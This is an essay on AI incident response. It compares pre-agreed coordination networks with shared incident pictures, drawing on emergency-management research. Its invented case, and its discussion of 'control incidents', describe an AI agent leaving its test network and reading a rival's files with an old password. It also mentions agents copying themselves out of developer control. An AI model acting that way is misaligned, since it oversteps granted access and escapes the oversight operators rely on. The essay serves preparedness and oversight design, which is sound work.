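# Standing coordination networks and shared information pictures: what emergency-management research implies for incident response among frontier AI developers

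## The question and the terms it uses

Emergency management is the work of preparing for disasters, responding to them and recovering from them. Much of this work involves getting organisations that rarely work together to do so at short notice. A large flood brings in police, fire crews, ambulances, local councils, power companies and charities, each with its own staff, radios and understanding of the situation. Two remedies have long had advocates. One is a standing network of organisations that have agreed before a crisis who does what, who contacts whom and which rules they will follow. The other is a shared picture, a single up-to-date display or record of the incident that all the responding organisations can see. Some researchers add that neither can replace the ability to improvise. In 2026, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models,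 began to face the same coordination problem, because an AI agent that one company runs can now do damage inside another.

An invented case shows what each remedy would supply. Companies A and B both train frontier models and sell them to the same customers. One night A tests an AI agent, a model with software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks by itself, on a closed-off network. During the test, the agent uses an old password to read files on one of B's servers. The next morning, an engineer at A finds forty minutes of unexplained outgoing traffic in the log, guesses that a proxy setting was faulty, corrects it and moves on. The same morning, B's security team discovers that someone has read the files. The team assumes it was an ordinary criminal break-in, changes the password and starts looking for a thief. Each company has half the evidence, and neither has a reason to call the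 other.

In a standing network, A's engineer would have the name and number of a contact at B, and a duty to use them. A rule might require whoever runs a test to call the other members within four hours if traffic leaves the test network without explanation. A trigger is a condition, set by the members in advance, that obliges someone to notify or act. Here the trigger is the unexplained traffic, so the engineer would have to call whether or not they suspected that B, or even the agent, was involved.

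A shared picture would put the matching evidence in one place. If both companies posted to a common incident log, A's forty minutes and B's break-in would appear a line or two apart, with the same times and network address, and almost anyone who looked would see the connection. But A thinks it has fixed a proxy, and has no obvious reason to post anything unless a rule requires it. The phone call could also fail, because it may reach someone at B who has never heard of the break-in.

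Something close to this happened in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported a security incident, and the following week OpenAI said its own pre-release models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

### Situational awareness and the shared picture

A and B both lack situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The usual definition comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer whose early work dealt with fighter pilots. In 1988 she divided situational awareness into three levels. Level 1 is perception of the relevant facts. Level 2 is comprehension, or understanding what those facts together imply for one's goals. Level 3 is projection of how the situation will develop in the near future. A flood controller who reads that a river has risen by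 a metre is at level 1. She reaches level 2 when she sees that this threatens the only road to a hospital, and level 3 when she works out that the road will be under water by nine.

Endsley listed the errors people make at each level, and *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, a study of 200 incident reports, reproduces the list. The first entry under level 1 is that the data were not available. This was true of both A and B, since each lacked the half that the other held. But A's engineer also misread the data she did have, because a faulty proxy was the explanation that came to mind. On Endsley's list this is a level 2 error, the use of an incorrect mental model. News from B might have corrected it, or she might have overlooked the news because she believed she had already solved the problem. Endsley thought the most dangerous position was to have a wrong picture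 and be sure of it, since people in that position act boldly and draw others in.

"Awareness" can mean two things when several people have to act together. Saner et al. (2009) quote Endsley's definition of team situational awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that his or her own responsibilities require. They also give a later definition, by Endsley and Jones, of shared situational awareness as the degree to which members have the same awareness where their needs overlap. This distinction is helpful for rivals. Companies A and B don't need to know everything about each other's business, or even about each other's half of the incident, but both need the same handful of facts, such as a time, a network address and which password the intruder used.

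The shared picture, which the literature calls a common operational (or operating) picture, is a tool for producing that overlap. JESIP's *Common operating picture*, a page of guidance for Britain's emergency services, describes it as "a single point of reference for those involved" and builds it from three questions: what has happened, so what, and what might happen next. These questions nearly match Endsley's levels, but the first also covers what responders are already doing about the incident. JESIP does not require any particular technology, so the picture can be a dashboard with live maps or a written situation report.

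Emergency Management Victoria's *EM-COP* describes a working example, a web-based system in Victoria, Australia, that serves first responders, control centres, local government, relief charities and essential-service providers. The agency says the system leads to better and more timely decisions, but it is describing its own product. The need for such a system is easier to establish. FIRESCOPE, a joint programme of California's fire services, found that individual agencies' mapping software works well enough until a vegetation fire grows and other agencies arrive, when the different systems cannot pass incident data to one another.

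A shared picture is a display or a document, while situational awareness is a person's understanding of what is going on. Two agencies can study the same map and understand the situation differently because they have different jobs and look for different things.

### Liaison officers, incident command and joint protocols

A standing network consists of people, roles and written rules. The simplest element is the liaison officer, a person one organisation places in another, or assigns to it, to carry information and requests between them. *Liaison Officer* (2020), a draft job description from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), calls the post "a conduit of information and assistance". In the US, the officer belongs to the incident's command staff and, according to FEMA training material, is the point of contact for agencies, charities and private companies that are not represented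 in the command. During a wildfire, for instance, a power company's representative tells the liaison officer which lines are still live, and the officer tells the people directing the crews.

The incident command system is a standard set of roles and reporting lines that different agencies adopt for the length of an emergency. It normally covers six areas, which FEMA's *National Qualification System* lists as command, operations, planning, logistics, intelligence and investigations, and finance and administration. At a chemical spill, a fire officer from one county and an environmental specialist from a federal agency can work under the same planning chief even if they have never met, because both already know what a planning chief does. In FEMA's *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*, Roberta Runge of the US Environmental Protection Agency says that her agency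 hardly ever responds to anything very large without federal, state and local partners, and that if everyone brings different terms or a different management structure, "it becomes very difficult, very fast".

A joint protocol is a written procedure that several organisations have agreed to follow together, and it is narrower than a command system. One might require police to close a motorway before the fire service sends crews onto it. The four-hour rule for A and B would be a joint protocol with a trigger.

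### Sharing, reporting and responding

Discussions of AI incidents often treat "sharing", "reporting" and "response" as one activity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to separate them in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. In the brief, information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge, usually voluntary and in several directions. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority that a qualifying event has occurred. Incident response is the work of containing, repairing and recovering from an incident while it is under way. The table gives the Forum's comparison, with a last row that applies it to the invented case.

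| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continually | After the incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Several ways | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
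| Who | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |
| Companies A and B | A warns other developers that its agents have begun to try old passwords | A notifies a government office that an agent left its test network | A stops the agent, B locks the server, and the two compare logs |

The Forum keeps the three apart mainly because a rule written for one can damage another. If telling a rival about a weakness also counts as reporting it to a regulator, companies will tell their rivals less. A duty to report within a few days goes wrong if the form asks for a root cause that nobody could have found by then. And a law that makes companies report incidents does not give anyone the staff or plans to deal with them. These points are sensible, but the Forum's members would carry the reporting duties, and its preference for precise, limited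 triggers suits them. The Forum itself works on information sharing, and its members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. In slides with the same title as the brief, presented at a government workshop two days after it, the Forum says it has no part in mandatory reporting.

Emergency-management research bears mostly on response, where the brief has less to offer two companies in the position of A and B. It says that "the affected developer" leads the response, with outside help from lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies, but it does not list other developers. It is also unclear whether the affected developer would be A, whose agent caused the trouble, or B, whose server suffered it. The brief says that organisations with tested procedures and existing relationships respond better than those that build them under pressure,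 but offers no evidence for this. The emergency studies can help to settle whether it is true, and that is a large part of their use here.

### Control incidents and near misses

In October 2026, three US agencies gave the kind of event in the invented case an official name, "control incident". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced the term in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions without instruction, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security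 measures that the operator imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight. These limits can be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

Here, "without instruction" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the guidance treats the action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. One company may therefore need another's evidence just to classify what happened. Suppose A's agent had tried to get the password because of text on one of B's pages. A's logs might show the text, but B would be better placed to find out who put it there.

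The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both. In the invented case, A has had a control incident and B has had a cybersecurity incident, so the two companies could easily file the same night's events under different headings. Some control incidents involve no hacking. For example, an agent might move machinery, write to outsiders or make a payment without authority. In a press release about the guidance, the NSA (2026) defined a control incident more loosely, as any significant step by an agent that affects the real world in ways the user did not intend. The guidance's definition is easier to apply because an investigator can more readily check which limits an operator set than what a user had in mind.

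A near miss is an event that caused no control incident but could foreseeably have caused one. If A's engineer had found the gap in the test network on Monday, before the agent did, A would have had a near miss. B's logs would have contained no trace of it, so matching records could not have revealed it, and B would have learned of it only if A chose to share it. The Frontier Model Forum expects many near misses to fall below the threshold for formal reporting and considers voluntary sharing a better channel for them.

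### Two questions, and the order of building

Two questions are easily confused here. The first is whether a standing network or a shared picture does more to help emergency agencies, such as police, fire crews and councils, act jointly. Most of the evidence comes from case studies and exercises, which can show in detail how coordination broke down in one place but seldom what would have happened there with the other remedy.

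The other question is whether the answer holds among AI companies. It might not, because AI companies compete for customers, unlike fire services and the police. Anyone nearby can see a forest fire, but the record of what an AI agent did sits in one company's logs, and that company decides who reads them. When company A calls company B, it tells a competitor that it lost control of a model, and it may give B's lawyers the basis for a case. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The incident command system also assumes a shared commander, which the two companies do not have. These problems affect both remedies, but perhaps the common log more, because it requires disclosure every day, while a phone call discloses one fact to one person.

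Organisations can have both a coordination network and a shared information picture. JESIP advises that a shared picture should have a clear relationship with established command groups and sit on a secure common platform, so in British practice the picture depends on a good deal of prior agreement. A network can also depend on a shared picture, because people who have each other's numbers still need somewhere to record the facts once they start talking. The practical question is therefore what to build first and what depends on what. For A and B, a list of names and one rule about when to ring would cost very little and require little disclosure, while a common log would cost much more and require much more disclosure. The emergency evidence may help show whether the list and rule are of much use without the log.

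## The case for agreeing roles, protocols and contacts in advance

People who favour standing networks argue that time is short in an emergency. In the first hours of a fire, for example, responders have to fight it while also working out who is in charge, whom to call, and whether the situation is serious enough to call anyone. Little of this coordination depends on the details of the fire, so organisations could agree most of it months earlier. They will have to work out anything they leave unsettled during the emergency itself.

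### What organisations can settle beforehand

Suppose a wildfire crosses a county line, and each county's fire chief has legal authority on only one side. One chief wants the crews at a housing estate and the other wants them on the ridge. Either plan might work, but while the chiefs argue, the crews wait or get both orders. FEMA's *Resources for Senior Officials* (2019), a guide for mayors and other executives, addresses part of this problem with a written delegation of authority, in which the official sets out the commander's powers, priorities and limits. Many agencies will not let a commander take over without one. The mayor still makes policy, but the debate over how much to risk for empty holiday homes takes place before a fire starts. Companies A and B, the two developers in the invented case, have a smaller version of the problem if it is unclear whether the engineer on the night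 shift can stop an expensive test and call a competitor without waiting for a lawyer's approval.

Differences in vocabulary cause slower and less visible trouble. FEMA sets common names for the main jobs, facilities and equipment. It also sorts equipment into standard types, so a chief who asks another county for a fire engine knows roughly what will arrive. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) cites a similar standard, the nuclear industry's international scale for classifying incidents, as an example of how organisations avoid renegotiating meanings during a crisis. AI companies could easily misunderstand each other over an ordinary word like "contained". Company A might use it to mean that the agent has stopped running, while Company B takes it to mean that nobody still holds a copy of the agent's files.

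Without an agreed contact, responders also have to search for the right person. An engineer at A may know B only through a switchboard, a support form and a friend from university. The friend may well be the fastest route, but could have changed jobs or turned off their phone. A liaison post remains when its holder leaves, and the job involves more than passing on messages. According to FEMA training material, the liaison officer finds contacts for responders who ask for them and watches for problems developing between agencies.

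A protocol cannot create trust. Suppose a stranger calls B's security desk, says he works for a rival, and asks B to take a server offline and read out some log entries. An attacker would make the same call. If B's security lead has been through two exercises with the caller, she can recognise his voice and has some idea whether he exaggerates. Advocates of prior agreement think this kind of knowledge builds up slowly through shared work and cannot be produced in the first hour of an incident. FEMA separately says that using incident command for every incident helps responders sharpen and keep their coordination skills.

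Fixed triggers counter the temptation to wait before raising an alarm. Waiting is often reasonable for the individual, because the next hour may explain the odd traffic, the embarrassment of a false alarm falls on whoever raises it, and most of the benefit of an early call goes to others. A fixed trigger takes the decision away from that person. If a rule obliges A to call whenever traffic leaves the test network without explanation, the call is also routine and not an admission of fault. The International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries report disease outbreaks, work this way. Mengesha describes their deadlines for passing on a warning as a way to create common knowledge while the facts are still uncertain.

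If a trigger fires too often, people stop believing it and press for a less sensitive one, and if it fires too rarely, harm builds up unnoticed. Advocates of written thresholds accept this, but reply that a group can adjust a written threshold after it performs badly much more easily than it can adjust the individual judgment of twenty engineers.

### How incident command turns agreement into jobs

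Incident command is the most developed attempt to turn these ideas into jobs that people can do. California's fire services created it in the 1970s, US agencies adapted it for other kinds of emergency in 1982, and a 2003 presidential directive led to the national system that now includes it. Federal law still requires agencies to follow that system. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) sets minimum training for department staff who may have to take part in a response.

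At a warehouse fire, the first officer to arrive takes command and initially holds every function herself. As the fire grows, she delegates jobs. One person takes over operations and directs the hoses, while another takes over planning and works out what the next shift will need. She remains responsible for anything she has not delegated, so every job has an owner. Each person reports to one supervisor, and FEMA suggests about five subordinates per supervisor as a flexible guideline. When a more senior officer arrives, the first officer briefs him and hands over command, and everyone at the scene is told of the change.

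Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied a fire department and concluded that a thoroughly bureaucratic system was producing flexible and reliable organisations in very unstable conditions. Organisation theorists had long thought that bureaucracies do well in stable conditions and badly in volatile ones. The study traced the department's results to three things. First, commanders kept rebuilding the structure. They added and dropped roles, moved people between them, and started again from scratch when a plan failed, and decisions could pass to whoever knew most about the problem, even someone of low rank. Second, the department allowed improvisation within limits. Third, its officers worked to understand the scene and pass that understanding on. On this account, the standard roles make the flexibility possible, because firefighters can switch jobs in the middle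 of a fire when everyone already knows what each job is.

Film sets suggest that established roles help people coordinate outside fire crews too. *Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips*, Beth Bechky's study of film projects, found that crews assembled for a single production still coordinate smoothly because the roles carry over from one film to the next. Newcomers learn the finer points on set, through effusive thanks, polite reprimands and jokes about who does what. However, film workers learn these roles across the industry as they move between production companies, while two AI companies would have to teach their shared roles deliberately.

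Donald Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, uses network theory to analyse incident command. Moynihan (2008) explains in *Combining structural forms in the search for policy tools* that incident command combines hierarchy and network, which students of government often treat as opposites. It assumes that a crisis needs a network of responders and then puts a hierarchy in charge of them. *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Moynihan 2009) treats the result as a highly centralised way of governing a network. The hierarchy is temporary, and the network remains in place beneath it. The member organisations keep their own views and legal powers and share authority in practice, so the response depends on trust where the commander's formal control runs out. This gives advocates of incident command a reason to want relationships among responders as well as an organisation chart.

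For companies, the most relevant variant is unified command, used when no single agency has the authority or the means to run the response. FEMA says explicitly that it has no single commander. Representatives of each organisation approve common objectives and the staff below them work to one plan, but each organisation keeps its own authority. A and B could do this without either taking orders from the other. They might agree, say, to stop the agent, preserve both sets of logs, and establish by noon what it had read. They would still need to share the same goals for a day or so, which is harder to expect of two companies whose lawyers are already concerned about blame than of two fire departments.

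AI incidents also differ from fires because most of the effort after a rogue test would go into finding out what happened, rather than moving people and water. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met a similar difficulty with disease outbreaks. *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*, published by the IBM Center for The Business of Government, describes how the agency recast the standard roles and used them in the H1N1 influenza crisis. AI companies are therefore likely to borrow the method of fixing roles in advance, but probably not the roles themselves.

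### Why safety policies stop at the company's edge

Most large AI developers have published a safety policy that commits them to test their models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Mengesha credits these policies with setting real triggers, naming the body that will decide, and specifying what it must document. He also credits them with firm promises to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards, but this is now somewhat out of date for Anthropic, whose 2026 rewrite of its policy replaced its earlier commitments to pause with roadmaps and risk reports (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*).

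Mengesha objects that the policies cover only what happens inside one company. When a threshold is crossed, the company's own committee meets and the company restricts its own model. The policies also set separate thresholds for each type of danger, such as biological weapons and hacking, so they offer little help when an event does not fit within one type. One of his examples is a cyberattack that disables the safety procedures of a biology laboratory. Another is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, leaving it unclear how dangerous the situation is. In either case, other developers, cloud providers and government agencies would have to act while hearing one another's reasoning for the first time.

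He thinks the gap is structural, and that careful drafting alone won't close it. A company that keeps an engineer on call for its rivals' emergencies pays the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit, so each company does less of this than all of them would like. Managers also lose something when they write down what they would do. A vague position is useful in negotiations with regulators and competitors, and a published trigger limits what the company can decide on the day. (How far such motives lead companies to keep quiet about actual incidents is a separate matter, and an important one.)

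Mengesha's best argument, I should think the one that most deserves an answer, concerns disagreement.

 

People in the field differ enormously over how likely a catastrophe is, and they won't agree soon. Two companies can still tell each other what they would do if an AI agent escaped, even if they disagree about the chance of that happening. Response plans are therefore easier to exchange than risk estimates, and companies can exchange them before the disagreement is resolved.

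He supports this with experiments on climate cooperation by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a disaster. When the players didn't know where the danger point lay, cooperation collapsed. These experiments support his point less closely than they seem to, because the players were unsure about the danger point, whereas an exchange of plans removes doubt about what the other players will do. Doubt about other players surely matters too, but companies could know each other's plans perfectly and still not know how close they were to the danger point.

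### A registry of if-then plans

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority, to make the exchange happen. An independent technical panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios and their possible harms. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for the scenarios that concern them. Each plan would include the threshold at which the organisation would act, the actions it would take and the resources it has set aside for them. Mengesha also wants filers to disclose their reasoning from signal to action, because others can't predict how a company would behave in an unlisted case from its thresholds alone.

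His paper contains no worked filing. For company A, one might look like this:

| Item | Company A's plan |
|---|---|
| Scenario | An agent under test reaches a computer outside the test network, and nobody yet knows whose |
| Trigger | Outgoing traffic that the engineer on duty cannot explain within 30 minutes, whether or not she suspects the agent |
| First actions | Stop the agent; copy all logs before changing any setting |
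| Notice to others | Within four hours of the trigger, ring the registered contact at any company whose network address appears in the logs; if the addresses identify nobody, ring every member |
| Facts to give | Times, network addresses and any password the agent used, but nothing about the model or the purpose of the test |
| Who decides | The safety lead on duty, who needs no approval from executives or lawyers |
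| Reasoning | A false alarm costs a day of testing, while silence may leave another company hunting for the wrong culprit, so A calls before it knows the cause |
| Needed from others | The owner of the computer keeps its logs for 30 days and names one technical contact |
| Resources | One engineer on call at all hours; a contract with an outside forensic firm |

Filings would be dated and follow a standard form so that the registry's staff could compare them. Suppose B has filed a plan for an unexplained break-in, under which its team wipes and rebuilds the affected server within two hours. The plan is sensible for B, but A's plan depends on B's logs, and A may not call until the fourth hour, by which time B could have destroyed them. The reviewers might also notice that both companies have hired the same forensic firm, which has only one team. Neither company could have found these faults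 by improving its own plan. More generally, Mengesha says that organisations that plan alone can duplicate one another's work, adopt procedures that clash, or leave gaps that each assumes someone else has covered.

B could then amend its plan to copy the logs before it rebuilds the server. The companies would next hold drills, such as a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their moves as an organiser gives them news. The exercise might begin with unexplained traffic at A at two in the morning and end with the discovery that B's registered number rings in an empty office. The companies would correct the entry, and the panel would revise the scenarios based on lessons from drills and real incidents.

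Some of this would be sensitive, so the registry could publish the scenarios and share the plans only with the organisations that need them. To discourage empty promises, Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if its own trigger fired and it failed to act. The bond would work slightly against the rewards, because a company with money at stake has an incentive to file a narrow trigger that will almost never fire. Reviewers would have to be good enough to recognise such triggers and mark the plans down.

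Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could go wrong in several ways. Companies might file detailed plans that they have neither the staff nor the intention to carry out, or treat filing a plan as a substitute for preparing. The panel could choose the wrong scenarios, or fall under the influence of the companies or of officials who want a larger remit. He would still start, on a small scale, with a set of scenarios, some willing filers, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises. A group of companies or a single country could do this. Later participants would need procedures that are compatible but not necessarily identical.

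### Working groups that own the response

Under Mengesha's scheme, each company still carries out its own plan. Mehta (July 2026) would give much of the response to standing groups outside the companies. He borrows the idea of "macro-prudential" rules, which are aimed at a whole sector, from bank regulation after the 2008 crisis. Regulators had checked banks one at a time and missed risks building up across all of them, and Mehta thinks AI oversight has the same weakness. He is mainly concerned with the models that companies run internally, which are often their most capable and which the law hardly covers.

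Mehta proposes a response system that assigns responsibility before an incident occurs. It has finders, a coordinator and defenders, a structure adapted from a 2024 proposal by the Federation of American Scientists. Finders are the people likely to notice trouble first, such as a company's own testers, outside researchers or government evaluators. They send a structured report to a government coordinator, who ranks it by severity and passes it to a working group of defenders. There would be four of these groups, one each for cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each would commit in advance to playbooks that set out immediate steps, such as isolating a network or revoking access, rules for notifying others, and a way to escalate extreme cases to the National Security Council.

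The groups would be independent of the companies whose reports they receive. Their members would include government evaluators, outside experts and technical staff on rotation from the developers, who would step aside from cases involving their employer. Including developers' staff makes sense because the people who best understand a frontier model tend to work for the company that made it or for one of its rivals. As a result, the group handling a serious incident at one developer might include a rival's employee.

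One of the coordinator's tests of severity is a number that Mehta calls effective compute-at-risk, a rough measure of how much harm a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A stands for autonomy and R for reach, and both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the sector. In Mehta's example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, so its score is about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the coordinator uses the top of the plausible range for each factor, 0.85 and 0.25. The score doubles to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which exceeds Mehta's illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest controls. The method cleverly penalises secrecy in a system that depends on disclosure.

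The invented case exposes a weakness in the measure. Company A believed its test network was closed, so it would have reported a reach close to zero, and the agent would have scored as fairly harmless until it got out. Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models and has the coordinator recalculate when a model's reach changes. Both help, but A didn't know that the agent's reach had changed. The coordinator might also have trouble connecting the two companies' reports, because A's, if A made one, would go to the loss-of-control group and B's would probably go to the cyber group. Mehta has the coordinator look for links between companies, but his examples are of the same weakness appearing at two of them, such as one trick that defeats both companies' safeguards. Matching two reports of a single event is a different task, and closer to the purpose of a shared picture.

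Mehta presents the scheme as a voluntary pilot. The two US bodies he suggests as coordinators, the Bureau of Industry and Security and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have no power to demand incident reports. So if a playbook called for isolating a network, the company's own engineers would have to do it, and the company could refuse. He also addresses the risk that a government might use the reporting system to spy on companies or punish those out of favour. His safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the data and a date on which the scheme ends unless legislators renew it.

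### What the view has to show

The mechanisms are all plausible, but they are not evidence that prior agreements improve responses. Advocates need to show that organisations with a prior agreement contain the damage sooner, or make fewer harmful mistakes, than similar organisations without one. Signed protocols don't show this, and neither do drills in which everybody follows them. Mengesha notes that countries' actual capacity has lagged behind what they formally agreed to under the International Health Regulations, and concludes that AI companies should begin early. A sceptic could fairly take the same history as a sign that countries readily sign agreements without building the capacity to carry them out.

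Mehta proposes testing his system through exercises in which one side attacks and the other defends, and comparing the responses with those under present arrangements. He would measure how long it takes to sort and route a report, whether anyone adopts the recommended fixes, how long a compromise lasts and how good the disclosures are. The duration of the compromise is the most informative measure, because a coordinator could route reports twice as fast without shortening the agent's time on B's server.

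Real emergencies are harder to learn from because well-run organisations tend both to make agreements and to respond well, so the agreement may get credit that belongs to the staff. Advocates of advance agreements also have to say what evidence would count against their view. Incident command worked well in forest fires and seems to have failed after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, yet Moynihan observes in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* that none of the official reviews questioned the basic wisdom of the approach. The reviewers may have been right, since a sound system can fail when people use it badly. But if advocates credit the system for every success and blame the people running it for every failure, no disaster could show that the system was wrong.

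A prior agreement might help because the written rule gets A's engineer to pick up the phone, or because the people at A and B met while writing it. If the meeting is what helps, a registry of plans from companies that never drill together would be of little use. Field studies of liaison officers, joint protocols and earlier working relationships can partly separate these two explanations.

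## The case for a shared information picture

On 11 September 2001, the crew of a police helicopter over Manhattan saw that one of the burning towers was about to collapse. Their warning reached the police in time to save officers' lives but did not reach the fire service in time. The Dutch interior minister described this to parliament in *Beleidsnota Rampenbestrijding 2000–2004* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2005), a letter about why Dutch emergency services kept failing to inform one another. The minister saw the same weakness in two Dutch disasters, the fireworks explosion in Enschede and the café fire in Volendam.

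People who favour a shared picture think most crises go wrong because someone has the vital fact but the people who need it don't hear it in time. They also doubt that prior agreements can solve this, because a protocol covers only the kinds of fact its drafters thought of. Company A's rule, for example, requires the engineer to call when traffic leaves the test network without explanation. If the agent had instead got out through the server from which A's test machines download software, a route that A had approved, the traffic would have looked ordinary and the engineer would not have called. If A had posted a record of the agent's actions where others could see it, B's security team might still have recognised its own server.

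The helicopter story supports this view less than it seems to, because a radio link between the helicopter and the fire chiefs would also have worked, and somebody could have set one up years earlier. Advocates can reply that the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of agencies. Ten agencies make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and nobody can know beforehand which pair will need to communicate. With a shared picture, each agency needs only one connection.

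### From the armed forces to the fire service

The idea of a shared information picture came from the armed forces. In the late 1990s, American officers and defence analysts began to write about network-centric warfare. They argued that if units connected their sensors and radios, each could see what the others saw. The units would then understand the battle better, and in the same way, so they could adjust to one another without waiting for orders, and the whole force would act faster. For example, a ship whose own radar showed nothing could fire at a missile that another ship was tracking.

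*A Common Operational Picture in Support of Situational Awareness* (Sophronides, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2017) reviews how emergency services have adapted these military concepts. It lists design rules for a crisis information system, several of which are relevant to the complaint about fixed channels. Most emergencies are unique, so responders can't follow a detailed plan, and the system has to let them change who does what. People in a crisis have too much to read, so the system should filter information to suit each user but let users reach whatever the filter removed. It should also keep facts that seem useless, since they may matter later.

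The review also repeats a list of delays in incident response. Dispatchers may send the wrong help, or send it late, because they don't grasp how big the incident is. Crews need time to find the right equipment and travel. Gathering information, passing it around and deciding what to do also take time. A shared picture could shorten the delays in dispatching and deciding, but for slow preparation the review recommends joint exercises beforehand, which are part of the case for standing networks.

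The military theory assumes that soldiers serve one government against one enemy and that a commander can order a unit to share what it sees. Police and fire services lack this advantage because they have separate chiefs, and AI companies have separate shareholders as well.

### The Dutch diagnosis of 2005

The Netherlands took the idea further than most countries. In March 2004, the interior minister appointed a committee to advise within a year on improving the flow of information in disasters. Its report, whose title means roughly "No Longer Optional", concluded that the main obstacle to a joint crisis response was the lack of shared access to information among independent relief agencies.

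In one of its examples, residents evacuated after a bomb scare sometimes knew from the press that they could go home, but the police officers holding them back had not yet heard it from their commanders. In another, mayors and other officials watched television during large incidents because it was more up to date than their own staff, even though the reporters could not get onto the site and might be wrong. In a third, ambulance crews at a motorway pile-up could not see the medical records even of victims they had identified, so they could not check for diabetes before giving the standard treatment, which could kill a diabetic.

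These are anecdotes, and a committee asked about information will tend to find that information is the problem. But the public-order inspectorate had found similar gaps in one investigation after another, and the cabinet accepted the committee's conclusion.

Most of the cabinet's remedies were organisational, and the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations said explicitly that it did not want to centralise information. It wanted each service to name an official as its contact for information management, at least in each region, and regional control rooms to act as the hub. Joint exercises were to give information more attention. A council of the services would settle what they needed from one another, and the minister would be able to decide when they deadlocked. The ministry argued in its letter that blockages caused by how the agencies were governed required changes to that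 governance. The best-known official argument for shared information therefore came with named contacts, joint training and an agreed way to settle disputes, which a supporter of standing networks would recognise.

### How a shared picture comes together

The Dutch developed a method they call net-centric working. *Referentiekader Netcentrische Crisisbeheersing 2025* (Treurniet, 2025), the current national framework, defines it by four features. Each party keeps its own picture of the situation, suited to its job. Somebody manages the exchange of information. The parties maintain a shared picture that is always current. That shared picture is meant to support joint judgement and decisions.

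An invented ammonia leak shows how this might go.

| Time | Who posts | What they post |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Control room | Ammonia leak at a cold store beside the canal; size unknown |
| 02:25 | Fire service | Gas drifting east; crews spraying water to hold it down |
| 02:27 | Police | Road closed at the cold store; traffic diverted to the east |
| 02:31 | Ambulance service | Care home 400 metres to the east; 40 residents cannot walk |
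| 02:34 | Water board | Contaminated water entering the canal; lock gate can close within 20 minutes |

The control room's entry is the start picture, a few words on what has happened, where and how large it seems. Each service then adds what it knows. The police and fire entries are both accurate, but together they mean that officers are sending drivers into the gas. The information manager notices this, checks the wind direction with the fire service and alerts the police. The manager then merges the entries into a single situation picture that everyone can read.

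The police turn the traffic round and the water board closes its gate without waiting for orders. The mayor's team has to decide what to do about the care home, because moving forty frail people through the gas may be worse than keeping them inside with the windows shut. The team can decide sooner because it does not have to spend its first half hour asking each service what is going on.

Under the framework, the person in charge can still do two things. They can bring another party into the network, such as a hospital or the owner of the cold store, and they can set the goal everyone should work towards. The parties largely decide for themselves how to reach it.

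Much of this depends on the information manager. All the facts needed to spot the diversion error were on the screen by 02:27, but five busy people could easily have read them without connecting them. Treurniet warns that exchanging information achieves little unless somebody works out what it means for the decisions at hand. A picture can also mislead people by showing what is easiest to count. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Dutch picture and the policy built on it focused on infection numbers, and the wellbeing of young people got proper attention only later.

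### Coordinating without prior ties

The strongest claim for the method is that a good enough shared picture can replace both a commander and a history of working together. The water board closed its gate because it could see the contamination, and it could have done so without ever having met the fire chief. The Dutch framework partly supports this claim, since it takes shared goals and mutual dependence, rather than hierarchy, as the starting point of the network.

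This works only if the water board is willing to post, and it might hesitate if the entry would show that it had left a faulty gate unrepaired for a year. In its brief on information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum calls such exchange "heavily trust-dependent" because it is reciprocal, with each participant giving something up in the expectation that others will do the same. A shared screen does not create that expectation, and in Dutch exercises responders tended to care more about getting information than supplying it.

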